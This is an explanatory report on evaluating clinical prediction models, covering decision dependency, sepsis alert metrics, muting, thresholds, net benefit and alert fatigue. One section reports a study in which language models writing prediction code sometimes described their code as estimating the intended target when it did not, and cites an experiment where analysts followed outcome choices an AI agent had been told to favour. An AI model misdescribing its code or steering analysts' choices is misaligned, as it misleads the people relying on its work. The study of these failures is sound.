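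Two further assumptions are easy to overlook. The first is that "untreated" means the same care in the old records as it will for future patients, so the estimate goes out of date if a ward loses half its nurses. The second is that one patient's treatment does not affect another's outcome, which is doubtful when giving someone the last intensive care bed makes another patient wait.

Doctors often start antibiotics hours after a sepsis model's score, because the patient has got worse in the meantime. A developer who keeps only patients who never got antibiotics will drop many of those who worsened, and the estimated risk will be too low. With the Sepsis-3 label, this training set would contain no cases, because the label requires antibiotics. The developer would have to predict an outcome whose definition does not include treatment, such as death or organ failure.

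### Adding patients treated at home

*Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used better data for the original question. The 2,287 patients came from five institutions in the US and Canada, including some treated at home. The models predicted a "dire outcome", which meant death within 30 days, a severe complication, or admission to intensive care for breathing failure, cardiac arrest or shock.

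Cooper and colleagues tested their best model, a neural network, on 686 patients. It would have sent 394 of them home, and five of those (1.3%) had a dire outcome. Doctors had treated 280 at home, and five of those (1.8%) had a dire outcome. The model seemed able to keep many more people out of hospital with no added harm. They estimated that this could save about $1.5 billion a year among US emergency patients alone.

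But of the 394 patients the model would treat at home, doctors had treated 132 in hospital, and the calculation assumes that these patients would have done equally well at home. The paper's figures give some reason to doubt this. Three of the 132 had a dire outcome (2.3%), despite the extra care, compared with two of the 262 patients whom both the model and the doctors would treat at home (0.8%). These numbers are too small to settle the question, but they are what we would expect if doctors had admitted people who were sicker in ways the model missed.

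Cooper and colleagues say that their assumptions almost certainly do not hold exactly. In support, they cite a controlled trial of 1,743 pneumonia patients, in which giving clinicians a model's predictions of death reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. The trial is stronger evidence than any calculation from old records, though its doctors could presumably still admit a patient who worried them.

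### Predictions that make themselves come true

Decision dependency can also begin after launch, when the model's predictions change the treatment. The most dangerous case is when doctors withhold care from people because the model predicts they will die.

Suppose a model sorts 200 comatose patients into 100 who are likely to die and 100 who are likely to live. If all 200 got full treatment, 60 of the first group and 20 of the second would die. The model's PPV would be 60%, and its AUROC about 0.71. But if doctors trust the model and withdraw life support from everyone in the first group, all 100 die. The PPV rises to 100% and the AUROC to about 0.92, because the 40 additional deaths the model caused count as correct predictions.

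A hospital that monitored only accuracy would conclude that the model was working better than expected. If the developer then retrained it on the new records, the next version would learn that patients like these always die. The asthma error would be easier to catch, because patients whom the model had called safe would go home and die in unexpected numbers. (A useful alert distorts its own record in the opposite direction, since a patient whom staff treat in time can look like a false alarm.)

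Comparing patients' outcomes would reveal the harm, because 120 of the 200 patients die with the model and 80 die without it. Cooper and colleagues proposed a comparison of this kind in 1997. They thought it would be unethical to assign pneumonia patients to home or hospital at random, since some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggested randomly giving some clinicians access to the model instead.

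### Outcomes that nobody observed

Doctors can make pessimistic predictions come true even when no model is involved. After a cardiac arrest, many patients remain in a coma, and doctors and families may withdraw life support because they expect no recovery. The patient then dies, and nobody learns whether they would have recovered with continued treatment.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 cardiac-arrest patients. For 1,429 of them (57%), nobody could know whether they would have recovered under continued treatment, either because doctors had withdrawn or limited treatment or because a second crisis, such as the failure of several organs, had intervened.

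Developers have often labelled all patients whose treatment was stopped as not recovering. According to Shen and colleagues, a model trained this way mostly learns to predict when doctors stopped treatment. Leaving these patients out is equivalent to training on only one treatment group. It requires conditional ignorability, the assumption that, given the recorded data, the decision to stop treatment was unrelated to whether the patient would have recovered. That assumption is hard to believe here, because doctors stopped treatment when they judged that the patient would not recover, and they based that judgment partly on what they saw at the bedside.

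Shen and colleagues therefore used clinical experts' guesses from an earlier study. Three to five experts read a summary of each of the 1,429 patients' cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have regained consciousness and left hospital alive if life support had continued. They chose from seven categories, ranging from no chance to more likely than not.

The researchers evaluated their models separately on the two groups. For patients with known outcomes, they used the AUROC and the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome. For patients with unknown outcomes, they measured how closely the predictions matched the experts' guesses. Models with similar AUROCs on the known outcomes could give very different probabilities to the patients whose outcomes were unknown. When the researchers trained their own model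 to agree more closely with the experts, it generally became less accurate on the known outcomes.

A hospital that looked only at the usual AUROC would miss this trade-off. But agreement with experts is a weak standard, because if doctors in this field are too pessimistic about certain patients, the experts may be too. Shen and colleagues accept that the experts' guesses are imperfect and do not treat them as true outcomes. They also note that collecting the guesses takes so much of clinicians' time that few hospitals could do it routinely.

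### Tests that only some patients get

An outcome can also be missing because nobody ordered the test that would have revealed it. The patients with results are then a selected group, and a model's measured accuracy applies only to them. A hospital considering a model built elsewhere has the added problem that its patients may differ from those at the original hospital.

Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, propose a way to correct for both. They start with the model's error on each tested patient at the original hospital and multiply it by

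Each patient's weight is how common such patients are at the new hospital divided by how common they are at the original one, then divided by the chance that such a patient gets the test.

A tested patient therefore counts for more if doctors rarely test similar patients, much as the rare ward patients did in the asthma example. Ulichney and Coston combine these weights with a second model that predicts the error from patients' features, which makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in either the weights or the second model.

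The researchers tested the method on US intensive care records. In experiments with simulated outcomes, where they knew the true error, it was less biased than the alternatives at all three hospitals whose patients differed from the original ones. They then used real test results, including BNP, a blood marker of heart strain. At two of the three hospitals, the uncorrected error estimate for predicting high BNP was well below the corrected one. Nobody can check how close the corrected estimates are to the true error, because the untested patients have no results.

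The method assumes that recorded features fully explain who gets tested, apart from chance. When Ulichney and Coston simulated an unrecorded factor that affected both testing and the outcome, every method they tried became more biased as the factor grew stronger. A doctor's suspicion is often such a factor, and researchers cannot detect its influence directly from the data. The solution is to test some patients whom doctors would not have tested, as the diabetes project planned to do with its home kits.

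A more cautious approach is to calculate how bad a model's performance could be. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) does this for a related problem, in which some kinds of patient are less likely to enter the dataset. The method requires full data from the wider population on only some of the factors behind selection, plus averages and variances for the other variables. The developer still has to identify the remaining factors.

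### Language models as the analyst

Developers increasingly ask large language models to write the code for prediction models, which can leave the choice of what to predict to the language model. Zhang and Coston tested whether 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic would account for decision dependency. They tested six in August 2026 and five newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, in September.

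The health-care task used synthetic records from Obermeyer and colleagues' study of care management. The aim was to find the patients with the greatest future need, so the right target was the expected cost of a patient's care *without* a place in the programme. Zhang and Coston acknowledge that cost is still a poor stand-in for need. Each language model was given a description of the problem, a list of the variables and ten example rows, then had to write the code and explain it. The researchers varied how much guidance they added and asked each model 30 times per version.

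Acceptable code trained only on patients outside the programme, used the inverse weights, or included enrolment as an input and set it to zero for predictions. Another language model graded the answers without running the code. In a check of 105 answers from the newer models, its grade for the code matched an author's in 104.

| Guidance in the health-care prompt | Correct code, six earlier models | Correct code, five newer models |
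|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2% |
| How the programme affects costs and how staff will use the predictions | 57% | 99% |
| The same, with a full description of the target | 72% | 99% |
| The target in mathematical notation, and the ignorability assumption | 96% | 100% |
| The target, the assumption and the procedure | 100% | 100% |

The researchers set similar tasks in child welfare and job training. When they stated the target, assumption and procedure, 99 to 100% of answers were correct in every setting. Without guidance, the newer models got 23% right in child welfare and 78% in job training. Zhang and Coston suspect the job-training result was higher because the dataset is famous among researchers who study cause and effect.

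Many answers described the problem but left the code unchanged. Among the newer models' unguided answers, 60 of 150 did this for health care (40%), 86 of 150 for child welfare (57%) and 21 of 150 for job training (14%). Of the 60 health-care answers, 25 included an explicit warning that the code did not estimate outcomes without the intervention. Someone who ran the code without reading the text would not have learned of the problem.

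The unguided prompt never stated the target, so an answer that predicted costs as recorded arguably met the request. The mistake would also have had little effect on average in this dataset, since only about 0.9% of the patients were in the programme. It would matter more among the highest-risk patients, where enrolment is concentrated. But a hospital analyst may well write a similar prompt, and may not question the result. Zhang and Coston cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour.

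The results suggest that explaining in the prompt how past decisions affected the outcome is an easy precaution. Zhang and Coston recommend also naming the outcome, the decision, the inputs available before the decision and the records to train on. Someone should then read the code to see which patients it uses and how it weights them, because the model's explanation of it can be wrong. When the earlier models got some plain-language guidance, 129 of their 1,619 answers contained code that was wrongly described as estimating the intended target.

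Correct code can still give a wrong answer if the method's assumptions fail, and the language models seldom mentioned them. When the prompt specified training only on untreated patients, just 11% of the newer models' correct health-care answers mentioned any assumption behind the method. People who know the ward need to judge whether doctors chose whom to treat for reasons missing from the records.

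## Measuring performance as clinicians meet it

The second Epic sepsis model produces a score every 15 minutes, so a patient who stays for three days gets 288 scores. Most published accuracy figures reduce these to one score per stay, but nurses see alerts one at a time. The same model can look excellent or nearly useless depending on whether a researcher counts stays or alerts.

### One patient, five scores

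Suppose doctors eventually order cultures and antibiotics for the woman on the surgical ward, and she meets the criteria for sepsis at 8:30 p.m. To keep the example short, assume the model scores her only every three hours and a score of 25 or more triggers an alert.

In *hospitalisation-level* evaluation, researchers judge the model once per stay, usually by its highest score before onset. Here that score is 41, which counts as one success because it is above 25. In *prediction-level* evaluation, they judge every score. This requires a *time horizon*, the period after a score within which sepsis must begin for an alert to count as correct.

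| Time | Score | Hours until onset | 4-hour horizon | 8-hour horizon | 12-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | 9 | 14.5 | Correct silence | Correct silence | Correct silence |
| 9 a.m. | 14 | 11.5 | Correct silence | Correct silence | Miss |
| Noon | 31 | 8.5 | False alarm | False alarm | True alert |
| 3 p.m. | 18 | 5.5 | Correct silence | Miss | Miss |
| 6 p.m. | 41 | 2.5 | True alert | True alert | True alert |

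The same noon alert is a false alarm with an 8-hour horizon and a true alert with a 12-hour one. The horizon also affects *lead time*, the gap between an alert and the onset, which is 8.5 hours if the noon alert counts as true and 2.5 hours if it doesn't.

Under prediction-level evaluation with the 8-hour horizon, the 3 p.m. score counts as a miss, even though the woman had alerts at noon and 6 p.m. *Early prediction of respiratory failure in the intensive care unit* (2021) notes that a model could score perfectly under this kind of evaluation only by raising an alarm every five minutes, which nurses would not want.

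Some intensive care researchers therefore count episodes and alarms separately. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) defines sensitivity as the share of episodes with at least one alarm beforehand, and precision as the share of alarms followed by an episode within eight hours. *Dynamic Survival Analysis for Early Event Prediction* (2024) calls these event recall and alarm precision, and adds the time from the first alarm to the event. By these measures, the model caught the woman's one episode, and one of its two alarms was correct.

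### Six false alarms or 24

Tuttle and colleagues applied both kinds of evaluation to the same 31,951 stays, using scores that staff could not see. For the hospitalisation-level figures, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the stay for everyone else. For the prediction-level figures, they started two hours after admission and, at each hour of the stay, took the highest score from the past two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. They then averaged the hourly results, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

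| | Per stay | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV at a threshold of 25 | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alarms per true alert | 6 | 24 |

The PPV falls partly because sepsis is much rarer in any eight-hour period than in a whole stay. If a patient develops it on the second day, any alert during most of the first day would be false. Rarity can't explain the lower AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common the condition is.

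Other studies of this model found a smaller gap. Dutta and colleagues also used an eight-hour horizon and found an AUROC of 0.89 per stay and 0.84 per prediction. The hospitals in their study had retrained the model on local records, while the three hospitals in Tuttle's study used the general version.

How a study averages results over time may also matter. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same number of hours after admission. Pooling scores from all hours adds easy comparisons, such as a very sick new arrival against someone recovering on the fourth day. In Tuttle's data, 72% of sepsis began within 12 hours of admission, and alerts were also far more common early in the stay. A model could therefore perform fairly well on pooled data just by giving new arrivals higher scores.

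Performance also depends on where the patients are. Dutta and colleagues' prediction-level AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Mild emergency cases are easy to rank, whereas most patients in intensive care already have abnormal vital signs and blood tests. A hospital that wants an alert for its wards should ask for the AUROC measured on wards.

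### Why the highest score misleads

Clinicians don't know in advance when a patient's sepsis will begin. Tuttle and colleagues knew the onset times, so for each patient with sepsis they could take the highest of up to 32 scores from the relevant eight hours. If the same patient had triggered a false alarm two days earlier, the calculation excluded it. Patients without sepsis had no such period, so their highest score came from the whole stay.

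So the sensitivity describes eight hours, while the specificity describes an entire stay. Tuttle and colleagues consider each figure meaningful by itself, but they object to combining them in an AUROC because the result doesn't correspond to any decision a clinician makes.

Length of stay also distorts measured performance, because a patient with more scores has more chances of a high one. Suppose each score of a healthy patient has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold by accident. Someone who leaves after 19 scores has a 17% chance of at least one false alarm, and someone with 288 scores has a 94% chance. A real patient's scores resemble one another, so the true difference would be smaller. In Tuttle's study, half of the patients without sepsis left within 4.7 hours, or about 19 scores, which made the model look better than it would have if they had stayed longer.

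The distortion can also make a model look worse than it is, as it may have done in Kamran and colleagues' study of the first Epic model. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) used 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin to test a model trained on American intensive care records. Patients without sepsis tended to have longer records than septic patients had before onset, so they had more chances of a high score. The researchers corrected for this by pairing each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen septic patient and ignoring any scores after the hour at which the septic patient's sepsis began. This raised the AUROC based on each patient's highest score by 0.08.

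The same matching had almost no effect on the prediction-level AUROC in Berlin, which was 0.67. On the American test data, it lowered the AUROC by 0.06, from 0.84, probably because it removed the hours just before discharge, when patients are stable and easy to classify. Do and colleagues prefer to keep those hours in a prediction-level evaluation because a live model would keep scoring patients until discharge, but they consider matching essential for the highest-score method.

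### What muting does

Many hospitals mute alerts for some hours after the first, so that staff don't get the same warning repeatedly. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting after every alert, the prediction-level AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often trigger false alarms early, and the muting then blocks the correct alerts that would have followed.

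For example, the noon alert for the woman on the surgical ward mutes the model until 8 p.m., so the 6 p.m. alert never appears. The muting ends only half an hour before she meets the criteria for sepsis.

How much harm this does depends on how the nurse responded to the noon alert, which the simulation leaves out. Losing the second alert may not matter if the nurse kept checking on the woman. But if the nurse glanced at the chart and dismissed the noon alert, muting removed the best remaining chance of a warning.

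Muting greatly reduces the number of alerts. In Do and colleagues' Berlin data, each patient without sepsis triggered an average of 0.55 alarms an hour at a threshold with 80% sensitivity, and four hours of muting cut this to 0.14. A unit with 20 such patients would still have about 67 false alarms a day. Wong and colleagues also found that eight-hour muting sharply reduced alerts, but the PPV remained low.

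The circulatory failure system muted alarms for only 30 minutes, or until the patient had an episode and recovered, if that came sooner. A hospital can test several muting rules on stored scores and count how many correct alerts each one hides.

### One model at four health systems

Wong and colleagues evaluated the second Epic model on 227,091 encounters at four American health systems, each of which had retrained it on local records. To compare the sites, they set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of septic patients at some point before onset. They then used the same thresholds to evaluate individual scores.

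| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 38.9% | 44.2% | 71.5% | 60.3% |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| AUROC per stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| PPV per stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| AUROC per prediction, 4-hour horizon | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
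| Alerts to check per true alert, 4-hour horizon | 69 | 60 | 24 | 43 |
| Alerts to check per true alert, 12-hour horizon | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Alerts to check per true alert, rest of stay | 8 | 4 | 7 | 4 |

The last three rows describe the same alerts. At Michigan, staff would check 69 alerts for each one that came within four hours of sepsis, but only eight for each one that came at any time before it. Wong and colleagues suggest that the whole-stay figure suits a response such as adding the patient to a watchlist. If the alert sends a nurse to the bedside straight away, the four-hour figure is closer to what the nurse will experience.

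However, every score above the threshold counts as a separate alert in these figures. A patient whose score stays high for five hours generates 20 alerts, so 69 alerts may come from far fewer than 69 patients. A hospital would have to apply its own muting rule before estimating the number of visits.

MetroHealth had a better AUROC than Oregon but a lower PPV, because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

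One reason the thresholds differ so much is that retraining can change the scale of Epic's score, so a 25 at one hospital may not mean the same as a 25 at another. Another is that the patients differ. Wong and colleagues think the model is better at detecting sepsis that starts before a patient arrives than sepsis that develops in hospital, where other illnesses complicate detection. Michigan had the smallest share of cases that began in the emergency department and needed the lowest threshold, while Emory had the largest share and needed the highest. If a hospital's septic patients get low scores, it has to lower the threshold to catch them, and more patients without sepsis will then cross it. At Michigan, 17% of patients without sepsis crossed the threshold, compared with 6% at Emory.

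Lead times also require careful interpretation, because a longer warning is not always more useful. The median time from alert to sepsis onset ranged from 1.9 hours at Emory to 10.3 hours at Oregon. Wong and colleagues measured from the first alert of the stay, and a quarter of the warnings at Oregon came more than 81 hours before onset. An alert that early may have reflected the patient's general poor health instead of a treatable infection. Do and colleagues doubt that an alarm more than 12 hours ahead would lead to any specific treatment.

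### When accuracy tracks benefit

Even a well-chosen accuracy figure doesn't measure what happens after staff respond. In *Performance metrics for intervention-triggering prediction models do not reflect an expected reduction*, Schuler, Bhardwaj and Liu (2020) worked out when such figures can still serve as a proxy for benefit.

They start with a model that scores each patient once, such as one that estimates a newborn's risk of sepsis in the next week. Suppose the intervention multiplies every patient's risk of the bad outcome by the same number, ρ. The number of outcomes the alerts would prevent is then

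(1 − ρ) × TP,

where TP is the number of true positives in old records, meaning patients whom the model would have flagged and who went on to have the outcome. If the intervention halves the risk, a model with 100 true positives prevents 50 outcomes and one with 80 prevents 40. The first model is better for any intervention that works, so the hospital can compare the two by sensitivity without knowing ρ.

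This assumes that nobody in the old records received the new intervention and that it works equally well for everyone. The second assumption often fails, because the patients at highest risk are not always those who would benefit most. For example, if 200 patients will deteriorate, one model might find the 100 who are too ill to save and another the 100 who would respond to treatment. Both models have a sensitivity of 50%, but only the second could help patients. Without the assumption of equal benefit, the number of true positives is only an upper limit on the outcomes that alerts could prevent.

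Performance is harder to measure when a model scores the same patient repeatedly. If a nurse treats the patient after the first alert, the later vital signs, scores and outcome may all change. Old records show only what happened when no nurse responded to an alert. Schuler and colleagues therefore argue that unless alerts have no effect on patients, prediction-level counts can't estimate the number of future alerts or their benefit.

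They recommend counting only the first alert for each patient and treating any later outcome as one that staff might have prevented. This gives a fair estimate of how many patients will trigger an alert, and an upper limit on the benefit. They compared this method with two others using real scores from the Advanced Alert Monitor, which estimates hospital patients' risk of deterioration every hour. These are the results at a threshold of 4%:

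| What counts | Alerts | Alerts followed by deterioration | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every hourly score, 12-hour horizon | 406,987 | 28,879 | 7.1% |
| One score per patient, four hours after admission | 12,591 | 904 | 7.2% |
| First alert only, deterioration at any later time | 61,753 | 8,351 | 13.5% |

The upper limit can be far above the real benefit. Schuler and colleagues also simulated a trial in which they knew how well the intervention worked. At the lowest alert threshold, the first-alert method gave a limit of 702 prevented outcomes, and the alerts prevented 606. At the next threshold, the limit was 348, but the alerts prevented only 74. The gap was probably wider there because a higher threshold delays the alert, and the simulated treatment failed if it came too late.

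Tuttle's and Do's teams both want more prediction-level evaluation, because they want to know how often an alert is right when it appears. The advice from Schuler and colleagues seems to conflict with this, but it is meant for estimating benefit. The first-alert method is poor at measuring how often alerts are right, because it counts a Monday alert as correct when the patient collapses on Saturday. Prediction-level figures from scores hidden from staff do measure this, though they may change once staff start responding.

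### A score that rewards early warning

Another approach is to use a measure that rewards timely warnings. PhysioNet, which shares medical data for research, tried this in a 2019 competition to predict sepsis in intensive care. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020) report in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* that 104 teams submitted 853 entries. Each algorithm had to give a yes-or-no prediction of sepsis for every hour of a patient's stay, and each prediction earned or lost points.

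In the scoring rules that Reyna, Josef and colleagues published on the challenge page in 2019, predicting sepsis earns points from 12 hours before onset until three hours after it, with a maximum of 1 point at six hours before. Failing to predict it loses points from six hours before onset, and the penalty grows to as much as 2 points an hour. Predicting sepsis in a patient who never develops it loses 0.05 points, as does predicting it more than 12 hours before onset. The organisers then rescaled the total so that the best possible algorithm would score 1 and one that never raised an alert would score 0.

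This *utility score* revealed a failure that the AUROC had not. The teams had training data from two hospital systems, but the organisers also tested the algorithms at a third. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (Reyna and Clifford, 2020) reports that the winning entry scored 0.43 at each of the first two and −0.12 at the third. By this measure, patients at the third would have been better served if the algorithm had raised no alarms. All of the top five entries scored below zero there.

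The AUROC showed little sign of this. The algorithms' order by AUROC was nearly the same at the third system as at the first two, with rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. By utility score, the correlations were −0.03 and 0.01. A likely reason is that the utility score depends on the threshold for a positive prediction, and a threshold tuned to two hospitals did not suit a third. Wong and colleagues' thresholds of 14 to 37 suggest the same problem.

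The score still depends on the organisers' judgement about how much each error matters. With the values they chose, 20 hours of false alarms cancel out one perfectly timed hour of warning. Reyna and colleagues invite hospitals to choose their own values, but a nurse and a hospital manager may disagree about them, and the choice could change which entry wins.

The score also has the weaknesses of its label. The organisers dated onset from the first culture or antibiotic, or from organ failure if that came earlier, so an algorithm could earn points for an alert two hours after a doctor had started treatment. Because the score counts each hour separately, an algorithm does best on a septic patient by alerting every hour. The twentieth false alarm lowers the score no more than the first, although by then staff may have stopped looking at the alerts. A hospital could reduce these problems by dating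 onset from chart review and scoring each alert that remains after muting, instead of each hour.

### What to report

The right unit depends on the response. If one alert puts a patient on a watchlist until discharge, the hospital should count patients. If every alert sends a nurse to the bedside, it should count alerts. The AUROC remains useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold, as long as both have the same patients, label and horizon. For a model that will send alerts to staff, a report should contain at least the following:

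- **The conditions of the test.** These include the label, the share of patients with the condition, the type of ward, the version of the model, and whether staff could see the scores. Patients without a usable score belong here too, because they are missed cases for the hospital even if the study excludes them.
- **AUROC per stay and per prediction.** The report should explain how the researchers chose the score for each stay, and whether patients with and without the condition had similar lengths of time to reach a high one.
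- **The share of cases with at least one timely alert.** "Timely" should mean early enough for the planned response, so an alert ten minutes before onset would not count. The hospital should also report how many of these alerts came before staff acted on a suspicion.
- **PPV per alert, with the planned threshold and muting rule.** The main horizon should match the time in which staff could help. A shorter and a longer one beside it would show how much the result depends on that choice.
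- **The spread of lead times.** The median can hide a large group of patients with almost no warning, so the report needs at least the quartiles, and it should state which alert the clock starts from.
- **The total workload.** This means alerts per day on each ward and the share of patients who ever trigger one. For patients admitted through the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found a threshold at which staff would check about five patients for each one with sepsis. That sounds manageable, but 36% of those admitted would have triggered an alert.

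## Setting the alert threshold and limiting false alarms

When a hospital lowers its alert threshold, staff find more of the patients who are in danger but also make more unnecessary visits. The right threshold depends on how much a useful warning is worth compared with an unnecessary visit, so a hospital can't choose it by accuracy alone.

### From harm and benefit to a threshold

Suppose a true alert brings an average benefit B, and a false alarm does an average harm H. For a patient whose risk of sepsis is r, the expected value of an alert is

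r × B − (1 − r) × H.

This is positive when

r > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the threshold, p. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* gives an example in which a true alert does 19 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, so p is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. In an example from *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, missing a cancer is four times as harmful as doing an unnecessary invasive procedure, so p is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

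*Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* points out that doctors can rarely measure H and B. But only their ratio matters, and the people who will respond to the alerts can estimate it. A hospital can ask them how many patients they would check to find one with sepsis. If they say 20, p is 5%, and if they say 10, it is 10%. Nurses and managers will probably give different answers, so it is better to work out the results for a range of values than to argue over one.

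B is an average over all correctly flagged patients, including those whose doctors already knew. Suppose a useful warning is worth 19 false alarms, but staff learn nothing new from half of the true alerts. The average true alert is then worth 9.5 false alarms, and the alert threshold p rises from 5% to about 9.5%.

The formula also needs a probability. The Epic score isn't one, so a hospital has to check its own records for how often patients with each score later developed sepsis. Published studies may not help much. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* (Singla, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reviewed eight studies and found that few reported calibration.

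### What a false alarm sets in motion

The harm of a false alarm depends on what staff do in response. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes how Adam Hart, a nurse, was helping in the emergency department of a Nevada hospital when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. The record system flagged her for sepsis, and the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required.

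Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give the fluid anyway because of the alert, but he refused. A doctor who overheard them ordered dopamine instead, which raised her blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is one nurse's account, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The article doesn't report whether the woman had sepsis, so the alert may have been correct. The danger came from the treatment the protocol called for after the alert. If an alert only asks a nurse to look at the patient, a false alarm takes a few minutes. If it starts fluids or antibiotics, H includes their side effects. Suppose needless fluids do five times as much harm as a needless visit, and the benefit of a true alert still equals the harm of 19 needless visits. Then p is 5/(5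 + 19), or 21%, instead of 5%. The same model may need one threshold for a bedside check and a much higher one for treatment.

### Net benefit

*Net benefit* measures whether a set of alerts does more good than harm at a chosen value of p. It is

TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p),

where TP is the number of true alerts, FP the number of false alarms and n the number of patients. The fraction p/(1 − p) equals H/B, so it converts false alarms into the same units as true alerts. At a p of 10%, nine false alarms cancel out one true alert.

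Tuttle and colleagues provide enough data to calculate the net benefit of the second Epic model. At a score threshold of 25, it correctly flagged 650 stays out of 31,951. Its specificity of 87.6% implies about 3,832 false alarms. Per 1,000 stays, that is 20.3 true alerts and 119.9 false ones. At a p of 10%, the net benefit is 20.3 − 119.9/9, or about 7, which is equivalent to finding seven septic patients per 1,000 stays with no false alarms.

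A hospital should compare the model's net benefit with that of two simple policies, alerting for everyone and alerting for no one. A model is useful only if it beats both, according to *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 stays.

| p | False alarms worth one true alert | Epic model at 25 | Alert for everyone | Alert for no one |
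|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | +14 | −18 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | +7 | −75 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | −10 | −209 | 0 |

The model's net benefit reaches zero when p equals its PPV, 14.5%. At that point, the model produces about six false alarms per true alert, the most staff would accept. If they would accept only four, the hospital would do better to switch the alert off or raise its threshold. Alerting for every patient would beat the model only if p were below about 1.5%, the share of unflagged patients who developed sepsis.

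A positive net benefit doesn't prove that 25 is the best threshold. The PPV is an average over everyone flagged, and patients who barely cross the threshold usually have a below-average risk. Suppose 2,000 of the flagged patients scored between 25 and 35, and 120 of them (6%) had sepsis. If p is 10%, those patients are not worth an alert. Raising the threshold to 35 would lose 120 true alerts, remove 1,880 false ones, and increase the net benefit from 7 to about 10.

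The same threshold also performs differently in patients of different ages. A threshold of 25 flagged 32% of patients over 69 who did not have sepsis, compared with fewer than 1% of those under 34. However, it detected only 35% of sepsis cases in the younger group. The PPV was higher in that group (22.9% compared with 13.7%), so a lower threshold might be worthwhile for younger patients, but only 54 of them had sepsis, which is too few to be sure.

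All these figures overstate the model's performance because they are calculated per stay, so ten false alarms during one patient's stay count as one. A true alert also counts in full no matter how late it comes, and a quarter of the true alerts in the study came 45 minutes or less before onset.

When each prediction is counted separately, the same model raised 24 false alarms for every true alert. A hospital with a p of 5% accepts at most 19 false alarms per true alert, so a net benefit of +14 per 1,000 stays becomes a loss. Nurses would probably experience a rate between the two counts, because most hospitals would not send out every repeated alert.

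### When alerts compete for attention

Net benefit counts each alert separately. It gives the fiftieth false alarm of the week the same weight as the first, and it assumes staff will respond to a true alert no matter how many false ones came before it.

Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a rapid response team in California, told Scientific American that roughly half of the alerts from his hospital's central monitoring team are false. By the standards of the table above, a PPV of 50% would be excellent. Yet hospital policy requires staff to evaluate every alert, which pulls them away from patients already flagged as high risk. (His employer, Kaiser Permanente, said that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors these tools.)

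Most studies of alert fatigue measure overrides, alerts that staff dismiss without following the advice. *Evaluation of Provider Clinical Decision Support System Adoption Rates* (Viswanadham, Jones and colleagues, 2026) examined 2.85 million alerts in primary care at a New York health system. Clinicians saw an average of 6.5 alerts per visit and acted on 14.65% of them. They were slightly less likely to act later in the working day.

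A high override rate can have causes other than tired or careless staff. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* lists causes such as duplicate messages, known exceptions and sound clinical decisions. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode about 60% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in people with kidney disease, most often because they planned to measure the blood pressure again.

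Comparing how people respond to different numbers of alerts is more informative. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) did this with 112 primary-care clinicians and nearly 1.3 million reminders in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient.

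Ancker and colleagues also tested whether clinicians get used to an alert. They followed six new reminders for months and found no steady decline in acceptance. Acceptance also didn't depend on how many patients a clinician saw. This suggests that the problem is too many uninformative messages at once, and that giving an old alert a new look would help little. But the study compared different clinicians, and those who got more reminders may have differed in other ways.

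*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* shows how hard it is to isolate alert fatigue. Clinicians were more likely to override these painkiller alerts with each additional one, but many of the alerts were for refills for patients who had already taken the drug. Ignoring a repeated warning may be good judgement when the patient tolerates the drug well.

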